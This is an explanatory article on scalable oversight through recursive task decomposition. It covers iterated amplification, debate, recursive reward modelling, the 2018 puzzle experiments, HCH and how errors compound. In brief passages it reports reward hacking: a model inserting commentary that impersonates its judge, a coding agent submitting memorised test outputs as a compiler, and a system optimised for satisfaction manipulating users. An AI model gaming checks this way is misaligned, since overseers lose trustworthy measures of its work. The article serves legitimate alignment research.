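# Whether training by recursive task decomposition reproduces intended behaviour on tasks that can be split

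## What recursive decomposition training is and what it would mean for it to work

Recursive decomposition training trains an AI model on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or check. An overseer (a person, a program or another model) splits the task into subtasks, splits those again where necessary, and builds the training signal from the answers to the subtasks. The term covers iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, which researchers proposed in 2018 and mostly discuss under those names. All three belong to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

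### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate or grade

People can label photographs, and a model can learn to copy the labels. Few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but they can judge an attempt, and a model can learn from their judgments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats these as two levels of difficulty and places above them the tasks that people can neither perform nor judge, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives as examples setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One could judge an economic policy by looking at growth several years later, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes so long to arrive.

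The problem has since become more practical. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that as AI systems take on broader work, it gets harder to write automatic checks that capture everything relevant about a task, and that many tasks have fuzzy or subjective descriptions.

Developers then tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues imagine using user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system optimised hard enough for satisfaction ratings may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern. Early in training, outputs with high proxy scores really are better. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the scorer, where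 superficial features determine the score. Reward hacking means raising the training score in such ways without doing the task as intended.

The pattern is easy to reproduce. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, show an Atari agent whose score from a frozen, learned reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found much the same with language models. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as its only judge, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. In the runs without debate, the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's write-ups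 shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Decomposition might help because someone who can't judge work on a whole task may well be able to judge work on its parts. But a training signal built from the parts can turn out to be another proxy for the intended behaviour.

### The methods

Amplification means letting an overseer, H, answer a question with the help of several copies of the current model, X. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out the standard version at OpenAI in October 2018. H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets X's answer, thinks of another, and after a fixed number of these composes an answer to the original question. The method needs no external reward, meaning a score for the whole task that does not depend on the decomposition, such as a hidden test or a known answer. Instead, the way H combines the parts implicitly defines a good answer. The copies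 do not have to work together efficiently. If ten of them together do 10% better than one, X can already learn from the result.

Distillation trains the model on each question paired with the answer that amplification reached, until it can give that answer directly in one call instead of many. This can mean far fewer calls, since if every question splits in two and the splitting goes 20 levels deep, a single answer takes about a million calls at the bottom level alone. The improved model then serves as the helper in the next round, and iterated amplification repeats these two steps. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compare distillation here to the older practice of distilling a large network into a small one. Christiano and colleagues expect the finished model to reach its answers without following the decomposition,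 perhaps by treating the problem as a whole.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed debate a few months earlier, in May 2018. Two models see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of disagreement through a potentially enormous tree of considerations. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which has no opposing debater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines consultancy as a single model arguing for an answer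 and responding to the judge's questions.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in November 2018. In ordinary reward modelling, one model learns to predict a person's feedback, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another. In the recursive version, an agent that people have already trained helps them judge the next one. For example, a person training an agent to write a fantasy novel would get help from an agent that summarises the plot, checks the grammar and tracks how the characters develop. The scheme requires that evaluating work be easier than producing it, and that the helper's task be simpler than the task being evaluated. Leike and colleagues call it an instance of iterated amplification. A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper, *New safety research agenda*, pointed out that Christiano had already suggested applying reward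 modelling recursively.

### A small example: 384 × 19

Evans and colleagues use multiplication to illustrate iterated amplification, though they never implemented this example. Suppose a model can already add large numbers, multiply single digits and multiply by ten. The overseer splits the product by the distributive law:

- 384 × 19 = 300 × 19 + 84 × 19
- 300 × 19 = 300 × 10 + 300 × 9 = 3,000 + 2,700 = 5,700
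- 84 × 19 = 80 × 19 + 4 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596
- 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296

Some of these steps need further splitting. For instance, 300 × 9 can be reduced to 3 × 9 and two multiplications by ten. The whole structure, from 384 × 19 down to the steps the model can do directly, is called the decomposition tree. Its longest branches have four levels of splitting, so the recursion depth is four.

Iterated amplification does not have to run this whole tree at once. By the time training gets to 384 × 19, earlier rounds should have taught the model to give 300 × 19 and 84 × 19 in one call each. Amplification then takes two calls and an addition, and the result, 7,296, becomes the training label for 384 × 19. The model trains on that label until it can produce the answer in a single call. Nobody looks up the correct product, so if the model had returned 1,586 for 84 × 19, the label would have been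 7,286, and training would have taught the model that wrong answer.

The question distribution is the range of questions, including subquestions, on which the model trains. Here it has to contain 84 × 19 and 4 × 19 as well as three-digit problems, or the overseer will ask the model for help with questions it has never practised.

### Three questions about whether it works

Intended behaviour is what the people who set the task want done, which may differ from what the training signal rewards. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual formal treatment, in which people's true preferences are a function from inputs to outputs that is hard for them to compute and easy for an AI. For 384 × 19, the function is multiplication. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An overseer can ask for separate estimates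 of cost, usefulness and risk, but has to make value judgements to combine them, so it's less clear that a definite function exists before someone makes those judgements.

Whether training produced the intended behaviour comes down to three questions:

1. Does a correctly executed decomposition tree give the answer people want?
2. Does the trained model match the tree?
3. Does the match hold on harder or unfamiliar tasks?

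For multiplication, algebra guarantees that a correct decomposition gives the right answer. For other tasks, most of the doubt may well be about whether the decomposition gives the intended result. Leike and colleagues warn that the subtasks have to cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent might optimise any missing aspect in an arbitrary direction. A model could therefore match an incomplete decomposition perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

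The whole can also fail when all the parts look fine. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of separate features, while hidden tests combined those features, for example in one database query that joins two tables, groups the rows and filters the groups. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, with a lot of scatter around the trend. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The gap shows that adding up scores for the parts did not measure how well the whole worked. Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, since an agent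 that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would score the same.

Multiplication also shows how a model can fail to match a good tree. Evans and colleagues note that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one call, even when trained on correct answers, and that no model can in general compress an exponentially large tree into a single call. The training procedure matters as well as the network's size. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two ways of training a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A model trained by standard fine-tuning settled on a solution that lacked the necessary links between distant digits. A model that had learned to internalise written-out working stored the partial products and retrieved them later.

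In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits, with the intermediate steps written out. The models then labelled slightly harder problems and trained on their own labels. This bootstrapping is similar to iterated amplification, but it isn't a case of it because no overseer splits the tasks. After seven rounds, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was 13.7%, and the models had often dropped intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues then trained five models in parallel, kept only the labels on which at least four agreed, and discarded suspiciously short answers. This gave near-perfect accuracy on products of up to nine digits by nine.

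Measuring only accuracy against known answers does not separate the first two questions. If a model gets 90% right, the missing 10% could come from a flawed tree or from imperfect distillation, and finding out which requires running the tree separately. The score is also weak evidence of how the model will perform on tasks outside the test set.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) draws a related distinction between outer and inner alignment. A training objective is outer aligned if people would like a model that pursued it. This is similar to the question of whether the tree is right. Inner alignment means that training produces a model that is trying to achieve that objective. This requires more than matching the tree's answers, because a model could match them on every test question for the wrong reasons.

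Answers to the separate questions also have to be compatible. The sceptical essay *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* objects that Christiano's replies seem to fix one difficulty while making others worse, and that no concrete set-up makes the whole scheme work at once. This might happen because splitting a task into very small steps makes each step easier to check but also makes the tree bigger and so probably harder to distil.

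### HCH, the ideal case

One can picture the tree without considering training by imagining a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. Christiano described this in 2016 and again in a LessWrong post, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), whose title is what the recursive acronym HCH stands for.

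According to Hubinger, iterated amplification by imitation would arrive at HCH given infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. No real model reaches it. Since HCH has no training failures, the only remaining question is whether people would want its answer. Hubinger sees some hope because the tree is made up entirely of people whose conduct the designers can influence, but those people might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose. The tree might also be too weak if some hard problems require flashes of insight that can't be reproduced by splitting the problem. Christiano saw a tension between the two worries, because the more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do.

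HCH is defined as a fixed point, a way of answering that stays the same when Hugh answers with its help. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, noted that there are probably many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh passes every question to the machine unaltered and repeats whatever comes back, any answer fits the definition. This ambiguity disappears if each question leads only to strictly easier ones and the easiest need no help, as with 384 × 19. For open-ended questions, somebody has to impose that condition, for instance by capping the recursion depth.

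## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles

The October 2018 paper on iterated amplification also reports the first experiments with it. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five puzzles involving permutations, graphs and tables. The experimenters withheld the known solutions during training and used them only to check the results. The models learned from answers that an overseer assembled from subanswers. The overseer was a short program instead of a person. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, explains that tasks beyond human ability were too hard for a prototype and that human overseers would have added complications.

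### Four processes at once

In the basic version of the method, the overseer H takes part in producing every training label. That would be far too slow with a human H, so the experiments add a second model, H′, which learns to do H's part. Training then consists of four processes running in parallel:

1. The system draws a question Q from the question distribution, and H answers it with help from the model, X. The system saves the whole transcript: Q, each subquestion with X's answer, and H's final answer, A.
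2. H′ trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict each subquestion that H asked and the answer that H gave at the end.
3. The system draws more questions, and H′ answers them with X's help. This time the system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, so that it can go straight from Q to A.

All of X's labels therefore come from H′, and H only has to provide enough transcripts for H′ to imitate. X's subanswers are mostly nonsense early on and mostly right later, so H′ has to keep learning how H reacts to them.

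As in the multiplication example, each label involves only one level of splitting, and X answers every subquestion in a single call.

Every question in these experiments refers to a context, such as a table that lists where a permutation sends each item. X reads the whole context, while H and H′ never do. They learn about it by asking primitive questions, each about a single fact, which the system answers immediately and correctly without consulting X. Christiano and colleagues have in mind contexts like a hundred-page design document. A person could ask what the design's biggest risks are and split that into questions about shorter and shorter passages, without reading the whole document.

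X is a transformer with six layers that encode the context and three that answer questions about it. X can reuse one encoding for many questions, including all the subquestions that H′ generates. This made training about ten times faster.

### The puzzles and their decompositions

Each puzzle has a size, N, which grows from 8 to 64 during training. The last column of the table gives the number of times the experimenters had to query H during training.

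| Puzzle | Context and question | How H splits the question | Primitive questions | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N items. What is σ^k(x), for k from 2 to 63? | Apply σ^(k/2) twice. If k is odd, round k/2 down and apply σ once more. | What is σ(x)? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | An 8 × 8 table for a function f, and N definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z). What is the value of x? | Find the values of y and z, then look up f(y, z). | How is x defined? What is f(a, b)? | 6,000 |
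| Wildcard search | A function f on six-digit binary strings, with values −1, 0 or 1, of which N are non-zero. What is the sum of f over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first wildcard by 0, then by 1, and add the two sums. | What is f of one string? | 10,000 |
| Union find | N vertices forming √N separate trees, each with one labelled vertex. What is the label in x's tree? | Find a vertex on the way from x to the labelled vertex, then ask for the label in that vertex's tree. | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | 20,000 |
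| Shortest path | A directed graph with N vertices and 2N edges. How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there and add 1. | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is the easiest to follow in detail. A permutation sends each item to exactly one item, with no two items going to the same place, and σ^k(x) is where x ends up after k applications. For example, with eight items, σ might move them round in the order 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 1. Suppose the question is σ^13(1). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the rule gives σ^13(x) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(x))), and H proceeds as follows:

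1. H asks X for σ^6(1). If X is right, the answer is 3.
2. H asks X for σ^6(3), and X answers 5.
3. H asks the primitive question σ(5) and gets 8, which is certain to be correct.
4. H gives 8 as the final answer, and X trains on the pair "σ^13(1), 8".

H can't ask the second question until X has answered the first, because it contains the first answer.

X needs to have already learned σ^6, which it learns in the same way. The rule splits σ^6(1) into σ^3(σ^3(1)), where σ^3(1) is 2 and σ^3(2) is 3. At the next level down, σ^3(x) is σ(σ(σ(x))), which H can work out from primitive questions alone. So σ^13 has a recursion depth of three, and exponents from 32 to 63 have a depth of five.

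The system writes exponents in binary, so 13 is 1101, 6 is 110 and 3 is 11. To find the next subquestion, H′ only has to drop the last digit, and if that digit was a 1, it finishes with one extra lookup. H′ also has a built-in mechanism for copying symbols from earlier steps. This probably explains much of why 7,000 queries were enough.

Expanding σ^k(x) completely takes k lookups, at most 63, and a pattern with six wildcards takes 64, so a computer could easily have run the full trees. OpenAI's announcement describes piecing everything together by hand as taking exponential effort. The trees do grow exponentially with depth, but the depths here were five or six.

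In the shortest path puzzle, X has to learn to find both the distance from x to y and the first vertex on the shortest path between them. To find the distance, H first checks for a direct edge from x to y. If there is one, the answer is 1. Otherwise, H asks X for the first vertex, z, and checks that there is an edge from x to z. If there is, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1. If not, H answers "?", which it uses in all five puzzles when the subanswers are inconsistent or inconclusive.

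To find the first vertex, H begins by asking X the very same question. X's answer is one candidate. H then gets a second candidate, choosing at random between asking X again and picking a random neighbour of x. If only one of the two is really adjacent to x, H returns that one, and if neither is, it returns a random neighbour. If both are, H asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. (The paper's listing has H measure how far each candidate is from z, but z is one of the candidates, so this is presumably a slip for the destination, y.)

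Evans and colleagues describe the 2018 decompositions as splitting a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. That description fits σ^13 but not this puzzle, where the subquestion is no easier than the question. This raises the same problem as HCH, that an answer which only repeats itself could be anything. Here the random neighbours provide alternatives, and comparing distances should eliminate the worse ones if the distances are roughly right, which in turn depends on the edge checks. The process therefore looks more like gradually improving a guess, as in reinforcement learning, than like splitting up a task.

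### The curriculum and the averaged model

Training began with puzzles of size 8. Whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its dataset, the maximum size went up a step, until it reached 64. At any time, half of the puzzles were the current maximum size and most of the rest were smaller. This curriculum isn't part of iterated amplification, and supervised learning needed one too, even with the true answers available.

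The 85% is agreement with the labels amplification produced, so the schedule didn't let any information about the true answers into training. But X could also have advanced in the schedule by agreeing with wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues excluded "?" answers from the count because those answers are easy to predict and don't show that the model has mastered anything.

The curriculum controls the size of the puzzles but not the recursion depth. For permutation powering, the system drew exponents with equal probability from five bands: 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. The paper describes the same mix for every size, so training included questions five levels deep from the start, when X couldn't yet answer questions one level deep. OpenAI's announcement describes the method as proceeding in stages, from small tasks to slightly larger ones. The experiments didn't impose that order on depth.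 X learned the shallow questions first because only those had sensible labels early on.

The even spread over bands also gives X plenty of practice on subquestions. A question about σ^13 leads to one about σ^6, in the band below, and that leads to one about σ^3, in the lowest band. Christiano and colleagues chose the distributions for all five puzzles so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing as a training question.

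Training could also become unstable, because X learns from labels that its own answers helped to produce. A few bad updates could spoil the next batch of labels, which would then make X worse. To reduce this risk, the experimenters answered subquestions using an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches, a technique known as Polyak averaging, instead of the latest version of X. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning. Deep Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses a slowly changing "target network" for much the same reason.

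### Comparison with supervised learning

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the same puzzles with the true answers as labels. They present the results as learning curves and do not state final accuracies. They report that iterated amplification solved the tasks effectively, with "at worst a modest slowdown" measured in training steps.

The curves show accuracy on held-out puzzles. A third of these are size 64, a third are size 8, and the rest are spread evenly in between. According to the paper, the graphs look essentially the same and reach similar maximum accuracies when the test uses only the hardest puzzles the model has encountered so far, which suggests that the mixture isn't hiding poor results on the largest puzzles.

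Amplification was not expected to outperform supervised learning. OpenAI states that the goal was to match it with less information, and Evans and colleagues point out that learning is generally harder when a model trains on its own answers than when it trains on correct ones. The supervised curve is therefore a rough upper limit, and the main question is how close a model can get to it without being given the answers.

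Iterated amplification appears to need far less information than supervised learning. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per puzzle, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Even ten million examples would be over 400 times the number of queries for shortest path and over 1,400 times the number for permutation powering.

However, these figures exclude the primitive questions that H′ issues whenever it looks up a fact in the context. It does this for millions of labels and always gets a correct answer. In the puzzles, answering these questions takes no work because the answer is already written in the context. OpenAI's example of a realistic task is defending a computer network, where one of the smallest steps is to judge whether a line in a log file is suspicious. A person would have to make that judgement, or a model would have to learn to make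 it and would sometimes be wrong.

H was also unusually easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expect to need far more queries for realistic tasks, where H′ might have to be a high-quality language model. They still think the saving will remain, because doing one step of decomposition with X's help is strictly easier than solving the whole task without it. This seems right, but one step could be as simple as dropping a binary digit or as hard as weighing the cost of a transit system against its risks.

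Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one label takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. The system then trains on each label about ten times before discarding it, so it spends about as long making labels as learning from them. The experimenters made the labels on a separate machine in parallel, so the elapsed training time did not increase.

### How accuracy spreads from shallow to deep questions

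At the start of training, X answers at random, so H can't use its subanswers. But H can answer some questions without X. In permutation powering, H can find σ^2(x) and σ^3(x) using only primitive questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then get σ^4 to σ^7 right with X's help, X learns to copy those, and so on for higher powers.

Christiano and colleagues plot this for permutation powering, with two curves for each depth, one for X answering alone and one for the amplified system (H′ with X's help). The amplified system's accuracy on squares and cubes quickly rises to 100%. X plays no part in those answers, so this also shows that H′ had learned at least the simplest decompositions. The paper gives no separate accuracy for H′ on the others.

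At every depth, X is less accurate than the amplified system, because X is learning to imitate it. The amplified system is in turn slightly less accurate than X is at the depth below, because it needs several of X's answers to be right at once. For σ^13, it needs two answers about σ^6. If X got 98% of questions about σ^6 right and its mistakes were independent, both answers would be right about 96% of the time.

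An answer at depth five depends on 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 separate acts of copying. If X copies 99% of its labels correctly at every depth and no errors cancel out, the answer will be right with probability 0.99^31, or about 73%. This calculation assumes that X has stopped learning. In the experiments, X kept training on questions of every depth, so as its mistakes on σ^3 became rarer, the labels for σ^6 improved, and then the labels for σ^13. X's accuracy on deep questions lags behind its accuracy on shallow ones but can keep catching up as long as the latter improves.

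The plotted curves also have a sawtooth shape, which comes from accuracy dropping each time the curriculum moves to bigger puzzles and is unrelated to the depths.

### Expert Iteration and AlphaZero

A very similar loop had already worked in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls it Expert Iteration and applies it to Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slow tree search, the expert, uses them to choose which lines of play to explore, and usually finds a better move. The apprentice then learns to imitate the expert, which makes the next search stronger.

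They measured each half of the loop separately in Hex. A network trained to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games per move won 87 of 162 games against that search. A single pass through the network was therefore about as good as the search it had copied, which corresponds to distillation. Using the network to guide the search corresponds to amplification, and the guided search beat the plain search in 97% of games. The guided search was about half as fast, but doubling the simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

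Anthony and colleagues explain that learning speed depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice picks up. The depth curves for permutation powering show essentially the same two quantities.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a loop of this kind to chess, shogi and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, has a network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. A tree search guided by the network produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game to the end, and the rules give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training minimises

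l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term distils the search into the network by pulling the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term only keeps the network's weights, θ, from getting too large. The external reward enters in the first term, which pulls the predicted result towards the actual one. The reward also affects π indirectly, because the search uses v to evaluate positions.

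AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero was still searching during those games, so the result measures the amplified system, which is the network combined with search. Evans and colleagues note that the network alone does not play perfectly. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to answer by itself in one call, although their curves suggest that a final round of amplification would have made its answers somewhat more accurate.

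In iterated amplification, the answer H′ assembles takes the place of π, and z has no counterpart. According to OpenAI, expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. This difference matters most when a network's judgements become inaccurate. In chess, the result of the game eventually contradicts the network's predictions. In the puzzles, only the answers to primitive questions are fixed by the facts. They guarantee that single lookups are right but provide no check on whether H combines them properly.

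Loops with an outside check have since become common for language models. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), the small model Qwen3 4B trained repeatedly on its own validated plans, and its performance on planning problems more than doubled within five rounds. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a limit to such gains, using problems whose solutions a program can check exactly. (The title uses "amplifies" in a looser sense than here.) Training helped in every round, but when both versions had many attempts at each problem, the original model overtook the trained one. Training had apparently made the model better at finding solutions that were already within its reach. This can't explain the 2018 results, because X started out answering at random and had no hidden abilities to bring out. It had to learn from the primitive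 answers and from H's way of combining them.

### What the models reproduced

If the program playing H had mistakenly left out the extra σ for odd exponents, X would have learned σ^3(x) as σ(σ(x)), σ^6(x) as that step applied twice, or σ^4(x), and σ^13(x) as σ^8(x). For the permutation above, it would have answered 1 instead of 8. Training would presumably have gone just as smoothly. H′ would have imitated the faulty rule, X would have matched the resulting labels, and the curriculum would have moved on to bigger puzzles. Only a comparison with the true answers would have revealed the mistake.

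As far as the curves show, X reproduced the function implied by a hand-coded decomposition and correct answers to the primitive questions. The experimenters knew in advance, from the algebra of permutations or the properties of graphs, that this was also the function they wanted in these five puzzles. Accuracy on the true answers can therefore measure how well X matched the tree. The experiments do not test whether a person's way of splitting up a question leads to the answer that person wants, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in their list of simplifications. The tests also stayed within the range of training, since no puzzle was larger than 64 and no exponent was higher than 63.

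X also did not necessarily learn to follow H's steps. OpenAI describes the models as learning the "direct algorithm" for each puzzle, but the evidence is accuracy curves, and the paper does not examine how the networks compute their answers. A network with nine layers is very unlikely to be following 63 arrows one after another. It probably uses a shortcut, perhaps computing σ^2, σ^4 and σ^8 for all the items at once while it reads the context. Christiano and colleagues consider the freedom to depart from H's steps important to the method, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be very inefficient.

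## What happens when subanswers are wrong

A mistake that X keeps making can get into the labels for harder questions, and then into the labels for even harder ones. The 73% estimate for permutation powering at depth five is a special case of a general formula.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a question at depth d needs two correct subanswers from depth d − 1. Even when the resulting label is right, X fails to learn it with probability ε. If a_d is X's accuracy at depth d, and the two subanswers go wrong independently, then

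a_d = (1 − ε) × (a_{d−1})²

The lookups at the bottom are always correct, so a_0 = 1. This gives a_1 = 1 − ε, a_2 = (1 − ε)^3 and a_3 = (1 − ε)^7. At each level the exponent doubles and goes up by one, so in general

a_d = (1 − ε)^(2^d − 1)

| Depth | Accuracy if ε = 1% | Accuracy if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 36% |

As long as errors are rare, each extra level roughly doubles them. To keep accuracy at 90% with 20 levels, ε would have to be about one in ten million. Accuracy also falls when each question needs more subanswers. With three instead of two, an ε of 1% gives only 30% accuracy at depth five.

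The formula is pessimistic in some ways. An overseer may notice that subanswers conflict, as H did in the shortest path puzzle when it checked that an edge existed. Errors may also cluster. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) considers a system that works out value-added tax in five steps, all of which have to be right. If the mistakes fall mostly on the same hard cases, the system gets more cases right than the product of the five accuracies would suggest. The most pessimistic assumption is probably that X copies wrong labels as faithfully as right ones.

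The formula is too optimistic in other ways. It assumes that H never makes mistakes and that ε is the same at every depth, although deeper questions are usually harder to learn. Evans and colleagues point out that a distilled model usually makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training data, and a wrong subanswer can produce such an input. In permutation powering, a wrong value for σ^6(1) still leads to an ordinary follow-up question, but a garbled summary of a contract might lead to a question that nobody would otherwise ask.

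Splitting a task contains some of the damage from mistakes. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that the working inside a subtask is discarded when the subtask returns its answer, so a mistake in that working can affect the rest of the task only through the answer. In one long chain of reasoning, the mistake remains in the text that later steps build on.

Multiplying accuracies can predict results fairly well when no training is involved. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had a language model reconcile ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They measured how much its accuracy per step fell as its context filled up, and how much accuracy was lost when a fresh copy took over from a summary. They used these measurements to predict how often a relay of copies, each handling five transactions, would succeed. The predictions were within 9 percentage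 points of the actual success rates at all three lengths. The study tested only one model on one task, with a chain of steps instead of a tree.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano described the problem in October 2016, two years before the puzzle experiments. He was worried about adversarial behaviour, which is more serious than a wrong digit. In his model, each copy of the AI follows an acceptable policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. If ε is 1%, a team of ten independent copies includes at least one adversarial copy almost 10% of the time. Repeated amplification could bring the failure probability close to 1.

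Christiano's proposed remedy, reliability amplification, takes a policy that usually works and builds one that works more reliably. Engineers do this with ordinary computers by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result, which reduces an error rate of ε to about 3ε². But that relies on there being one correct result for the good runs to agree on. Open-ended questions can have many good answers, so Christiano's version adds discussion:

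1. Three copies talk for a while, and each proposes an action.
2. Each copy votes for all the proposals it approves of.
3. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approval.

Two or more bad copies would probably win, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. Exactly one copy is bad about 3ε of the time. If the good copies can't tell good proposals from bad, the bad one wins a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to ε. So the scheme helps only if good copies recognise good proposals better than chance. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which the AI picks at random. If copies can't recognise good answers that differ from their own, voting can't get the failure rate below 1%.

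Longer tasks are harder because three copies may have three different plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the others to a plan they may be unable to continue. The copies would need to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue, but a bad copy that is much smarter than the others could sway that discussion. The discussion also takes time away from the problem, so the procedure makes the system less capable.

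Christiano's hope was to alternate the two kinds of amplification and come out ahead on both. Suppose reliability amplification makes failures R times rarer and costs Δ in capability, while ordinary amplification makes failures R′ times more common and gains Δ′. Alternating them works if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The condition is that the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost in restoring that unit. It uses logarithms because changes in reliability multiply. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but not certain.

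Taking the majority answer from three copies makes a wrong answer more likely on any question that most copies get wrong. Christiano treated failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

Reinforcement learning might need less protection from overseer errors than imitation does. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, the expected reward for an action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a terrible action still has a low expected reward. A model trained by imitation has no such margin for error, at least if it copies the overseer's failures too.

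### Random and systematic errors

With funding from Christiano, Richard Möhn set out to test whether training needs a separate reliability step. His plan, described in *Announcing the Farlamp project*, was to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, deliberately make the overseer fail, and see how this affected the overall failure rate.

Möhn's first experiments, in 2020, kept the original supervised learning and used a tiny model on permutation powering. The model became more reliable than its overseer, meaning the whole amplified system that produced the labels. Adding failures therefore reversed the result of the 2018 experiments, in which the trained model, X, was less accurate than the amplified system at every depth.

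Möhn considered this the one encouraging result. The other runs either confirmed how the code behaved or were spoiled by mistakes. Möhn left alignment research the same year. The result shows that a model can outperform a faulty overseer on an easy task, but it gives little idea of how much failure a model can tolerate on a hard one.

A simple calculation shows how a model could learn to answer correctly from an overseer that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the puzzle has 64 items and the overseer fails 10% of the time, each time naming one of the 63 wrong items at random. For any question, the right answer makes up 90% of the labels and each wrong answer about 0.16%. A model that learns these proportions and gives its most probable answer will be right every time. This would work even if the overseer failed 60% of the time, since the right answer would still make up 40% of the labels and each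 wrong answer less than 1%. In practice X rarely meets the same question twice and has to average over similar ones, but a rule such as "apply σ six times" fits most of the labels, while no rule fits the random mistakes.

If this averaging worked perfectly, X would be right at every depth despite the noise, and errors would not compound.

Systematic errors don't average out. If H always forgets the last step for odd exponents, X is trained only on wrong answers to those questions. The overall error rate matters less than whether the right answer is the most common label for each kind of question. A 30% error rate spread over many different wrong answers could do no lasting harm, but a 5% error rate that comes entirely from one kind of question would teach X to get that kind wrong every time, along with any harder question that depends on it. Someone who found out that a final answer was wrong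 would still have to work out which part of the tree caused the error.

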